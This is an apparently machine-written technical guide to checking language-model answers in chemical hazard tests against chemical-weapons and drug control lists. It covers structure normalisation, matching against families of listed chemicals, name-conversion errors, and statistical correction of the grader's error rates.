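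If a valid CAS number is on the list, the chemical it identifies almost certainly is too, apart from rare errors like the Agent Orange entry. But a chemical can be listed even if a search for its number or name finds nothing. A grader should first replace any deleted CAS numbers with current ones. It can then accept a match on a number immediately, and should compare structures if the number or name isn't found.

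### How alike two structures must be

Comparing structures raises the question of which differences matter. Suppose a list contained omeprazole, a common medicine for acid reflux. Pharmacies also sell esomeprazole, which is one of omeprazole's two mirror-image forms, and both drugs come as salts. The grader can compare them at several levels:

| Level | What it also accepts as omeprazole | What the same rule would wrongly merge |
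|---|---|---|
| Exact structure | Nothing | Nothing |
| Salts removed | Omeprazole sodium | Calcium fluoride, a mineral, with hydrogen fluoride |
| Isotopes ignored | Omeprazole labelled with heavy hydrogen | Water with heavy water |
| Stereochemistry ignored | Esomeprazole | A cough medicine with a controlled opioid |
| Tautomers merged | The form with a hydrogen on the other ring nitrogen | Under very broad rules, glucose with fructose |

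Exact matching makes no false merges, but it misses esomeprazole magnesium, which differs in both stereochemistry and salt form. To match it, the grader has to remove the magnesium, neutralise the molecule and ignore the stereochemistry.

Removing salts works well for medicines, where the metal is usually there to help the drug dissolve or stay stable, but it works badly for simple inorganic compounds. Calcium fluoride is not on the Australia Group's list, but if the grader removes the calcium and neutralises the remaining fluoride, the result is hydrogen fluoride, which is on the list. Sodium fluoride has its own entry, but the same procedure would report the entry for hydrogen fluoride instead. The safest policy is to match inorganic salts whole.

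Heavy water shows why a grader shouldn't ignore isotopes on every control list. It contains deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen, and nuclear export controls cover it because some reactors need it. A grader that ignored isotopes when checking a nuclear list would match ordinary water to heavy water and flag every answer that mentioned water.

The cough medicine dextromethorphan is the mirror image of levomethorphan, an opioid in Schedule II of the US Controlled Substances Act. The two have the same atoms and connections, so the first blocks of their InChIKeys are identical. A grader that compares only the first block, a common shortcut for ignoring stereochemistry, would flag an answer that recommended dextromethorphan for a cough.

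In their open-chain forms, glucose and fructose are related by a series of hydrogen shifts, so software whose tautomer rules allow enough shifts can treat them as one compound. The standard InChI keeps the two sugars separate, but it merges the two forms of omeprazole, where the hydrogen moves between two nitrogen atoms in a ring.

Official sources don't always specify stereochemistry consistently. The OPCW's guide prints a SMILES string and an InChI for sarin side by side as examples. The SMILES specifies how the groups are arranged around the phosphorus atom but the InChI doesn't, so an InChIKey computed from the SMILES wouldn't match one computed from the InChI. An evaluator who copies structures from official documents should normalise them the same way as structures from the answers.

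Normalising structures also removes duplicates when an evaluator combines several lists. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 3,819 records from drug, chemical and legal sources for *ChemGuard-MS*, a system that screens chemical requests to language models. They normalised the structures, removed duplicates and dropped a few records they couldn't process, which left 3,344 compounds. A merged compound needs to keep the labels of all its source records, because those labels may come from laws that treat its salts or isomers differently.

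### What each list treats as the same chemical

The choice of level is partly a legal question, and the lists answer it in different ways.

In 2016, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board recommended that an isotopically labelled form or a stereoisomer of a scheduled chemical "should be interpreted as belonging to the same schedule". The board also advised against relying on CAS numbers alone to decide what the schedules cover. It can't amend the treaty, but its advice is the best available guide to how a grader should read the schedules. Costanzi and colleagues suggest reading other control lists the same way.

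A note to the Australia Group's list sets a similar rule. The list covers any chemical with the same structural formula as a listed one, such as hydrates, labelled forms and all possible stereoisomers, whatever its name or CAS number. The note doesn't mention salts, and some of them have separate entries on the list.

The Australia Group lists triethanolamine, an ingredient of many cosmetics and cleaning products, and notes that it is also in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The hydrochloride salt has a separate entry, marked "Not Listed" for the Convention. A grader that removes the hydrochloride before checking the schedules will therefore report a Schedule 3 chemical, contradicting the Australia Group's entry. But several family entries in Schedules 1 and 2 explicitly include the corresponding salts, so the grader can't treat all salts as separate chemicals either and has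 to store a rule on salts with each entry.

Drug laws usually include salts, since most drugs are sold as salts and a law that left them out would be easy to avoid. Which isomers a law covers can depend on the drug. In the US Controlled Substances Act, "isomer" normally means an optical isomer, which is a mirror-image form. For the hallucinogens in Schedule I, it also covers geometric isomers, which differ in the arrangement around a double bond or ring, and positional isomers, which have the same core and the same groups attached at different places.

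A positional isomer of a listed drug has different connections between its atoms, so the first block of its InChIKey is different. A grader won't match the two even if it ignores salts, isotopes, stereochemistry and tautomers. To apply a law that covers positional isomers, the grader needs a separate test that compares the core and the attached groups but allows their positions to change, and that test would be wrong for most other drugs on the same list.

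Control lists can also exempt specific stereoisomers. The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act covers the stereoisomers of the drugs in its strictest class but excludes dextromethorphan by name. US law also leaves dextromethorphan out of its schedules. An evaluator who applies a general rule on isomers should enter these exceptions as separate structures, with their stereochemistry intact, and check for them before reporting a match.

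A practical arrangement is to store two keys for each single chemical on a list, the InChIKey of the exact structure and the InChIKey of the fully normalised structure. If the exact key matches, the grader reports a listed chemical. If only the normalised key matches, it reports a variant, names the difference, and applies that entry's rule. A reviewer can then see that an answer was flagged as "triethanolamine, as hydrochloride" and decide whether the relevant law covers the hydrochloride.

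### Testing a structure against a family

A family entry describes a fixed core, called a scaffold, and the groups that may be attached to it. Chemists call this a Markush structure. Drug companies use Markush structures in patents to claim thousands of similar molecules at once, and patent search software can already compare a molecule with one.

An invented entry in the style of the schedules shows how the test works:

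*Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) 4-hydroxybenzoates*

This describes the parabens, which preserve many cosmetics. The scaffold is a benzene ring with a hydroxyl group at one end and an ester group at the other. The variable part is the alkyl group on the ester, which the bracket limits to ten carbon atoms. According to the OPCW's guide, an alkyl group contains only carbon and hydrogen, has only single bonds, and may be a chain or a ring.

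A grader can test a structure in five steps:

1. Normalise the structure as the entry's rules allow.
2. Look for the scaffold in it.
3. Separate the group at the variable position and check that it is an alkyl group with no more than ten carbons.
4. Check that the scaffold carries nothing else.
5. Check the list of exemptions.

These are the results for six compounds:

| Compound | In the family? | Reason |
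|---|---|---|
| Methylparaben | Yes | The group has one carbon |
| Heptylparaben | Yes | The group has seven carbons |
| Dodecylparaben | No | The group has twelve carbons |
| Benzylparaben | No | The group contains an aromatic ring, so it isn't alkyl |
| Methyl salicylate (oil of wintergreen) | No | The hydroxyl group is next to the ester, not opposite |
| Methyl vanillate, a flavouring | No | The ring carries an extra methoxy group |

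An ordinary substructure search checks only whether one structure occurs inside another, so it would match methyl vanillate, which contains methylparaben's whole skeleton. Step 4 excludes it, and an evaluator who skips that step will get false matches from larger molecules that contain the scaffold. But some real entries are meant to work like a substructure search. One family in Schedule 2 covers any chemical with a particular arrangement of bonds, whatever else is attached, so step 4 would cause missed matches there. A chemist has to read each entry and decide whether step 4 applies.

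That Schedule 2 family excludes any chemical already in Schedule 1, so the order of the checks matters. A grader that tested Schedule 2 first would report the wrong entry for a Schedule 1 chemical that also fits the family's description. The family also exempts the insecticide fonofos by name, and a grader that ignored this exemption would flag it incorrectly.

Entries with two variable positions need one more rule. The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* states that if an entry refers to dialkylated chemicals and lists alkyl groups in brackets, every possible combination of those groups counts as listed. Suppose two equivalent positions may each carry any of four groups. There are four ways to use the same group twice and six ways to use two different ones, which makes ten molecules:

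`4 + (4 × 3) / 2 = 10`

One family in Schedule 2 contains ten molecules. *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) reports that these correspond to 84 known chemicals when salts and labelled forms are counted separately. The paper estimates that the first entry in Schedule 1 covers over two million chemicals, because its wording allows groups of up to ten carbons. Ten carbons can be arranged in an alkyl group in 507 ways, not counting those with rings.

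One could write out the ten molecules and look them up like single chemicals. Official bodies do something similar for the larger families, but include only members that somebody has reported. The OPCW adds chemicals to its *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) as countries declare them. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* assigns its own keys to chemicals without a CAS number, and says that it isn't comprehensive.

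A list of known members is fast to search and easy for a reviewer to check, but it doesn't include members that nobody has declared. This matters for a hazard test because a model may be able to work out a structure that isn't in any database. A pattern covers such structures, but one mistake in it affects the whole family. Reviewers can test the pattern against the official lists, where every known member should match. A chemist can add some near misses that should not match, such as methyl vanillate in the invented example.

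### Tools that check the lists

Tools for checking chemicals against control lists differ mainly in how much they use structures rather than text. *ChemCrow*, a chemistry agent from 2023, compares only CAS numbers. This is quick and mostly sufficient for the Australia Group's single chemicals. For the schedules, it can find only the examples printed under each family, because the other members have no number on the list. It also depends on an earlier step having found the right CAS number, and in the case that Costanzi and colleagues describe, there were nine to choose from.

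*SciGuard*, another agent from 2023, screens requests to scientific AI models and looks up the compounds in them on PubChem. PubChem lists far more synonyms than a control list does, and its records describe hazards such as toxicity or flammability, which help in judging a request. But a hazard warning isn't evidence that a chemical is on a control list, since petrol, for example, is toxic and flammable but isn't on any chemical-weapons list.

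Costanzi and colleagues built a prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT), that matches chemicals to control lists by structure. The user enters a name, a CAS number or a structural identifier, or draws the molecule. ChemAxon's commercial software Instant JChem converts the input to a structure and standardises it, so that variants of a chemical become equivalent. The tool then compares the structure with the single chemicals and family patterns in its database and shows the matching entries within seconds. By May 2023 the database held eight control lists.

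The Stimson Center, which led the project, tested the prototype in June, October and November 2022. The matching worked when the tool had a structure, but the tool had trouble converting names, so the testers had to look up chemicals in PubChem, ChemSpider and other databases to find an identifier it could read. The prototype also ran only on a desktop computer and couldn't process a batch of names, so it would not have suited a grader with thousands of answers.

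If a tool that checks structures against control lists reports no match, the chemical may be unlisted, or the name converter may have failed before any comparison took place. A grader has to record these as different results.

American University has since released a free web application by Stefano Costanzi, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists (CMF-CW). It uses its own software to convert names and other identifiers to structures and checks them against the Convention's schedules, the Australia Group's list and ML7, including the families. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so an evaluator should first try it on chemicals with known answers. It is useful for checking a grader's own patterns by hand.

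Commercial tools also exist for drug laws. A project organised by the Pistoia Alliance, a group of pharmaceutical and technology companies, led to two of them, ChemAxon's Compliance Checker and Scitegrity's Controlled Substances Squared. Both check structures against drug laws, including the families of chemicals those laws control. Costanzi and colleagues proposed adapting this technology to screen for chemical weapons because the drug industry had already solved much of the same problem.

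Control lists are public and short enough to search with ordinary code, so there is little reason to rely on a language model's memory of them. When Shao and colleagues asked eight models directly about the precursor status of four listed compounds, only 7 of the 64 answers cited a legal framework that applied to the compound. The sample is small, and a model with access to the current lists would probably do better. A model could also help a chemist turn the wording of a family entry into a pattern, provided the chemist tests the pattern before using it.

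These tools are only as current as their copies of the lists. Costanzi and colleagues describe a Belgian case in which three companies had exported chemicals to Syria without licences, including acetone and high-purity isopropanol. The European Union had required a licence for both since 2013. The companies argued at their trial that a Belgian customs tool didn't show the requirement, and their lawyer said the tool added isopropanol only in April 2018. The court convicted them in 2019. An outdated list would cause a grader to miss matches without anyone noticing, so each result should include the date of the list.

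The isopropanol rule also depended on destination and purity, which a structure doesn't include. It applied only to exports to one country at a purity of 95% or more. A grader can establish that an answer names isopropanol, but would need the rest of the answer to determine whether the rule applied.

### Listed chemicals and dangerous ones

Even perfect matching against the schedules would miss some chemical weapons, because the Convention doesn't define chemical weapons by its schedules. Under the definition that Costanzi and colleagues quote, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the Convention permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The schedules have the narrower role of listing the chemicals for governments and inspectors to declare and verify.

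Chlorine is in none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. Using it as a weapon, as Germany did at Ypres in 1915, would still violate the Convention today. If a test asks which gas Germany released at Ypres, a check against the schedules will not flag the correct answer, "chlorine".

The Convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals "not listed in a Schedule" that cause irritation or disabling effects which soon disappear. It prohibits their use as a method of warfare. The OPCW's advisers considered 60 chemicals and found that 17 fitted the definition. A grader that needs to recognise riot control agents has to add them from that advice, or from a list like ML7, which names six.

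A correct match can also mislead, because the answer may reveal no dangerous knowledge. If a question asks what protects teeth in toothpaste, "sodium fluoride" is a good answer, and it is also on the Australia Group's list. Triethanolamine in a list of shampoo ingredients is a similar case.

The grader should therefore judge whether a chemical is listed separately from whether the answer is hazardous. It can report which list entry covers a chemical named in the answer, and the date of that list. A chemist should decide what counts as hazardous for each question when writing the test, because that depends on the question and on the other information in the answer. For chemicals like chlorine, the chemist can add a supplementary list, labelled as the evaluator's own so that nobody mistakes it for the law.

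## What conversion errors do to the grade

Checking answers against a control list relies on the inference that the grader will flag any answer that names a listed chemical. This inference holds for a given answer only if the first four premises below are true. The flag is evidence of dangerous knowledge only if the fifth is also true.

1. The grader extracts the chemical's name from the answer.
2. A converter returns a structure for that name.
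3. The structure is the one the name refers to.
4. The grader's copy of the list covers that structure.
5. Being on the list goes together with the hazard that the question tests.

### Where each premise can fail

Grading can go wrong before name conversion, when the grader extracts the answer from the model's output. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* describes ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 short-answer questions. DeepSeek R1, one of the models tested, often ignored the requested answer format. Its score rose from 24% to 50% once the benchmark's developers used text patterns to find the answer in its output. Most of the gain came from questions with numerical answers, but a grader that expects a chemical name in a fixed place can miss it in the same way.

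Software also makes mistakes when finding chemical names in ordinary prose. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* tested this task on 25,351 chemical mentions in 3,000 abstracts. A specialist program scored 87.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and four general-purpose models scored between 91.3% and 94.4%. A grader may also extract the wrong name, for example if an answer mentions ethanol only to rule it out.

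The converter may return nothing. OPSIN lacks most drug names, and an exact lookup misses misspelled ones. The converter may also return a wrong structure. *Chemistry by Design (CbyD)* (2026), a dataset of reaction schemes, reports that the drawing program ChemDraw read common reagent abbreviations letter by letter and produced meaningless structures. This was among the most widespread faults found, and the dataset takes those structures from a curated dictionary instead.

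The grader can still miss a correct structure if it uses an outdated list or if it stores only the printed examples from an entry that covers a whole family of chemicals. A correct match may also have little to do with danger, as when an answer about toothpaste mentions sodium fluoride.

If each of the first four premises holds for 95% of answers and the failures are independent, all four hold for only about 81%.

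### Why "no match" doesn't mean harmless

An evaluator who treats "no match" as "harmless" assumes that the answer names no listed chemical and that any answer without one is safe. The first assumption fails whenever the grader misses the name, can't convert it, converts it wrongly or has an incomplete list. A grader that reports only "match" or "no match" gives the same result in all these cases as it does for a harmless answer about table salt. The second assumption fails for unscheduled chemicals that have been used as weapons, such as chlorine.

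A grader should therefore record failed conversions separately. Even then, "no match" shows only that the converted structure isn't on the list, and the conversion may have produced the wrong structure.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 200 of them name a listed chemical. Of these, 110 use a trivial or brand name, 70 use a systematic name and 20 use a misspelled name. The evaluator first tries a parser alone, then adds an exact database lookup, which finds 90 more of the trivial and brand names.

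| Kind of name | Answers | Caught by parser | Caught by parser or lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial or brand name | 110 | 11 | 101 |
| Systematic name | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misspelled name | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 81 (40.5%) | 171 (85.5%) |

The last row shows the grader's sensitivity, which is the percentage of answers naming a listed chemical that the grader flags. The parser reads every systematic name correctly but misses most of the listed chemicals, because the model seldom writes systematic names.

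Suppose the grader also flags 8 of the other 800 answers by mistake. Its specificity, the share of answers without a listed chemical that it leaves unflagged, is then 792 out of 800, or 99%. With both tools it flags 171 + 8 = 179 answers, so the observed rate is 17.9% when the true rate is 20%. The 8 false matches partly offset the 29 missed answers in the observed rate.

Those 29 are among the 821 answers that the grader didn't flag, so about 1 in 28 unflagged answers names a listed chemical. With the parser alone, it would be 119 of 911, or about 1 in 8.

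### Recovering the true rate

If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Flags come from listed chemicals that the grader catches and from unlisted ones that it flags by mistake:

`observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)`

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

`observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)`

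Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives the correction:

`true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

For the parser with lookup, the corrected rate is (0.179 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.855 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.169 / 0.845 = 0.20, which is the true rate. The parser alone would have an observed rate of 8.9% with the same 8 false matches, and the correction again gives 0.079 / 0.395 = 0.20.

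Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it, with a confidence interval, for evaluations graded by a language model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation. The formula also applies to a grader built on a name converter, because the algebra doesn't depend on why the grader makes mistakes.

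*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both raw and corrected rates. A language model judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed raw rates of around 20% by less than one percentage point. The formula would lower a raw rate of 6% to 3.3%, because false matches make up a large share of so few positives. Hazard tests in which few answers name a listed chemical have the same problem. If only 1% of answers named one, the grader in the example would produce more false matches than true ones.

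The correction estimates how many answers name a listed chemical, but it can't identify the 29 that the grader missed. It also magnifies any error in the observed rate. A one-point error becomes 1 / 0.845, or about 1.2 points, with the parser and lookup together, and 1 / 0.395, or about 2.5 points, with the parser alone. Adding the lookup therefore makes both the raw and corrected rates more precise.

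The formula fails when the grader flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on a company's transaction agents that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula can give only zero or a negative number. An evaluator whose grader finds no listed chemicals should read a sample of the answers before reporting that there are none.

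### Measuring sensitivity on the right names

The correction is only as accurate as the sensitivity it uses. OPSIN's result on PubChem's computed names, about 99%, is accurate for systematic names written by software, but only 35% of the listed chemicals in the example have systematic names. Using 99% as the sensitivity would turn the parser's observed rate of 8.9% into a corrected rate of 8.1%, less than half the true rate.

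The grader's error rates also have to be measured per answer, because the rate they are used to correct is per answer. *Catching One in Five* treats its own corrected figures as rough partly because its sensitivity described patterns of defects, while its observed rate described individual turns of a conversation. A converter's recall per name can likewise differ from a grader's sensitivity per answer. If an answer gives three names for one listed chemical, and the converter has an independent 60% chance of converting each correctly, the grader catches the chemical 93.6% of the time. Long answers also have more chances of a false match. With a 0.5% chance per name, an answer with ten unlisted names has nearly a 5% chance of a false flag.

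Naming habits can bias a comparison between models even more than they bias a single model's rate. Call the model in the example A. Suppose model B names a listed chemical in only 100 of its 1,000 answers, using systematic names in 90 and trivial names in 10. The parser catches all 90 systematic names and 1 of the 10 trivial names. At the same 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 9 of the other 900 answers.

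| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 10% |
| Observed rate with the parser | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with A's sensitivity (40.5%) | 20.0% | 22.8% |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Model A names listed chemicals twice as often as model B, but B has the higher raw rate. Correcting both rates with the sensitivity measured on A's answers still leaves B's rate higher than A's and far above its true value.

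Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data. Two language models judged answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one model's figures to correct both could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

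Fiedler explains that using one sensitivity measurement for several models is defensible if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. A name converter doesn't meet this condition because its success also depends on the kind of name. Evaluators should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each model, and for each group of prompts if they compare experts with laypeople.

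### How existing graders handle names

ChemIQ gives a model a SMILES string, asks for the systematic name, and accepts any name that OPSIN converts to the intended structure. GPT-4o named none of the 100 drug-like molecules correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, reached 35–44% at its highest settings. A correct name that OPSIN can't read still counts as wrong, but this should be rare for ordinary organic molecules with systematic names. The same rule would be much too harsh for a hazard test in which models may answer with a brand name.

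*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides the marking between a program and a language model. The program first applies fixed checks of chemical equivalence to structures, SMILES strings, equations and calculated values. GPT-5.6-Sol then marks explanations against a list of scoring points, giving a verdict, evidence and a confidence level for each. Doubtful verdicts go to a person, and the system archives every step. GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 23.2% when it attempted the whole problems itself with images, which is a good reason not to rely on it to compare structures. The description of the checks doesn't explain how the grader would convert a chemical name, so it is unclear how it treats a correct answer given as a name.

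Other graders are either less flexible about names or too generous. Hu and colleagues instructed their judge to give no credit for a substance's name if the question asked for its formula. That rule may suit an exam, but in a hazard test it would hide that the model knew the chemical.

*SCI-Verifier* (2025), a system for checking scientific answers, includes a prompt for a language model to list ten equivalent forms of a chemical name. The prompt's example for acetic acid includes "Sodium acetate form" and the formula C2H4O2, which also fits methyl formate. A grader that accepted everything on such a list would give credit for other chemicals.

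Few published hazard evaluations explain how they resolve names. *ChemSafetyBench*, from 2024, is a useful exception:

1. GPT-4o extracts every chemical name from an answer.
2. An external tool looks up the hazard classes of those chemicals.
3. GPT-4o receives the results and scores the answer's safety from 1 to 10.

The paper doesn't report how many names the lookup failed to find. If GPT-4o treats a name with no hazard record as safe, each failure raises the safety score. GPT-4o could also grade a harmless answer as unsafe, because the hazard classes include flammability and so cover even ethanol.

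Reporting standards haven't closed this gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests of their models. For automatic grading, its checklist covers which model did the marking, how the process worked, and whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automatic ones. It has no item on chemical names, so a developer could complete it without revealing that the grader failed to read half the names in the answers.

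### Trying converters in sequence

The simplest way to combine tools is to try them in order and stop at the first result. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) used OPSIN for compounds with a systematic name. For the others it queried PubChem and accepted a result only if the name exactly matched a synonym in the record after light tidying. It also recorded for users whether each structure came from OPSIN or PubChem.

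Recording the source matters because later steps often rely on weaker evidence. *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026) resolved compounds from two databases in two stages. The first stage required consistent structural evidence, and people settled conflicts. The second also allowed exact names, CAS numbers and formulas, but never approximate spelling. The second stage supplied 4% of the accepted records from one database and 27% from the other, a difference that a single total would not have shown.

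Using a language model only for names that rule-based tools and databases can't resolve also limits how many errors it can introduce. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, those tools and databases left 10.6% of name occurrences unresolved. In a test of language models on 41 of the hardest names, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 75.6% right. If that model had handled every unresolved name, its mistakes would have affected at most about 2.6% of all occurrences (10.6% × 24.4%).

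If OPSIN converts a trivial name to the wrong molecule, the search ends there, and the grader never queries the database that has the right one.

### Checking converters against each other

Running several converters on every name can reveal such mistakes if the converters don't make the same ones. Lowe's 2012 test on computer-generated names gives some evidence on whether they do. The table shows how ChemBioDraw and Marvin did on the names that OPSIN failed on.

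| Program that wrote the names | At least one was right | None right, at least one wrong | Neither returned a structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD/Name | 4.1% | 71.8% | 24.1% |
| ChemBioDraw | 45.5% | 51.8% | 2.6% |
| Lexichem | 7.7% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| Marvin | 17.0% | 68.4% | 14.6% |

For more than half of OPSIN's failures in every set, the other converters produced only wrong structures. Many of the names were probably faulty, but three parsers can still produce the same unintended structure, as they did for the amino acids that all three interpreted as the L form. The counts don't show how often the wrong structures were identical, so they give only an upper limit on how often the converters matched on a wrong structure.

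If two parsers tend to fail on the same names, both could be wrong much more often than if their errors were independent. Suppose one parser is wrong on 2% of names and another on 3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6 names in 10,000. If the second parser were wrong on 70% of the names that the first gets wrong, both would be wrong on 140 in 10,000. A parser and a database make a better pair than two parsers, unless the database derived its structure by parsing the same name.

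A grader that accepted a structure only when both tools agreed would discard too many structures. In the worked example, it could catch at most 81 of the 200 listed chemicals, because the parser reads no more than that. A better rule is to run both tools on every name and accept the structure if they agree or if only one returns a result. If they disagree, the name goes to a reviewer.

### Sending failures to a person

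Human review works best when the grader records its failures explicitly. In the worked example, suppose the converters returned nothing for all 29 missed chemicals and also failed on 40 answers without a listed chemical. A chemist would have 69 answers to check, which takes just under six hours at five minutes each. If the chemist resolves all of them correctly, sensitivity rises from 85.5% to 100% and the observed rate becomes 20.8%, with only the 8 false matches left to correct.

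Reviewing only the names that failed to convert misses those that converted to the wrong structure. The chemist should also check the flagged answers, which would remove the false matches, and a random sample of the answers that converted with no match. If time is short, the chemist can use a score for how doubtful each conversion is and check the most doubtful first. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, checking the least certain 20% of extracted reactions found 68% of the errors.

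### Building a test set for the grader

The test set should consist mainly of real answers from each model under test, written in response to the same kinds of prompt. Two chemists should label which chemicals each answer names and whether the list covers them, without seeing the grader's result. Some situations are too rare to appear often in a sample, so the evaluator should add a few constructed answers:

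| Case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Brand name for a mixture | Excedrin | All the ingredients, or candidates if the product is unclear |
| Misspelling | paracetomol | Paracetamol, with the correction recorded |
| Ambiguous name | xylene | Three candidates |
| Invented name | dimicillin | No structure |
| Near miss for a family entry | methyl vanillate, tested against the parabens | A structure, but no match |
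| No chemical | a refusal | No lookup |

The constructed answers need separate scores. Mixing them into the main sample would change its balance of names and distort the sensitivity.

About 190 answers that name a listed chemical are enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within roughly five percentage points. Measuring specificity takes more answers, because small errors in it matter. If a grader makes no false matches in 300 answers without a listed chemical, its actual false-match rate could still be as high as 1%.

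Random sampling is a slow way to find missed matches. In the worked example, a chemist who read 200 unflagged answers would find about seven missed matches. It is more efficient to label all 69 answers with failed conversions and 150 of the 752 that converted but had no match, then count each of the 150 about five times when calculating sensitivity. Without that weighting, the sample would overrepresent failed conversions.

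When the grader and the answer key disagree, both should be checked. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature*, 33 of the 1,724 name occurrences gave structures that disagreed with the key, and the team concluded that the key was wrong, not the converters. Four chemists had labelled the reactions independently and agreed completely on 94.5% of them, but a later audit changed entries in more than a third.

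The evaluator should keep the test answers separate from the ones used to improve the grader. Lowe had to draw new sets of names for his thesis because he had already used the failures in his earlier sets to fix OPSIN. *NISPO* developed its naming tool on 2.68 million molecules from patents and tested it on a separate set from PubChem.

### What to publish

A report on a hazard test should give these figures for each model:

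- the number of answers, and how many contained a chemical name;
- the share of names that each tool converted, and the share that none could, by kind of name;
- sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals and the number of labelled answers behind each;
- the raw and corrected rates;
- the number of answers that people reviewed, and how many grades they changed.

It should also state the version of each converter, the dates of the database copy and control lists, and the rules for salts and stereochemistry. Others need these details to reproduce the grades.

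An evaluator who has no labelled sample can still show how much the unresolved names could change the rate. In the worked example, the grader flagged 179 answers and couldn't resolve the names in 69 others. Counting all 69 as unlisted gives a rate of 17.9%, and counting them all as listed gives 24.8%. This range is more informative than 17.9% alone, though the true rate may lie outside it if the grader also converted some names wrongly.

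Developers can report all of these figures without naming dangerous chemicals. Where other details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its statement in the report. That body could check the labelled answers and confirm the sensitivity figure without releasing the answers.
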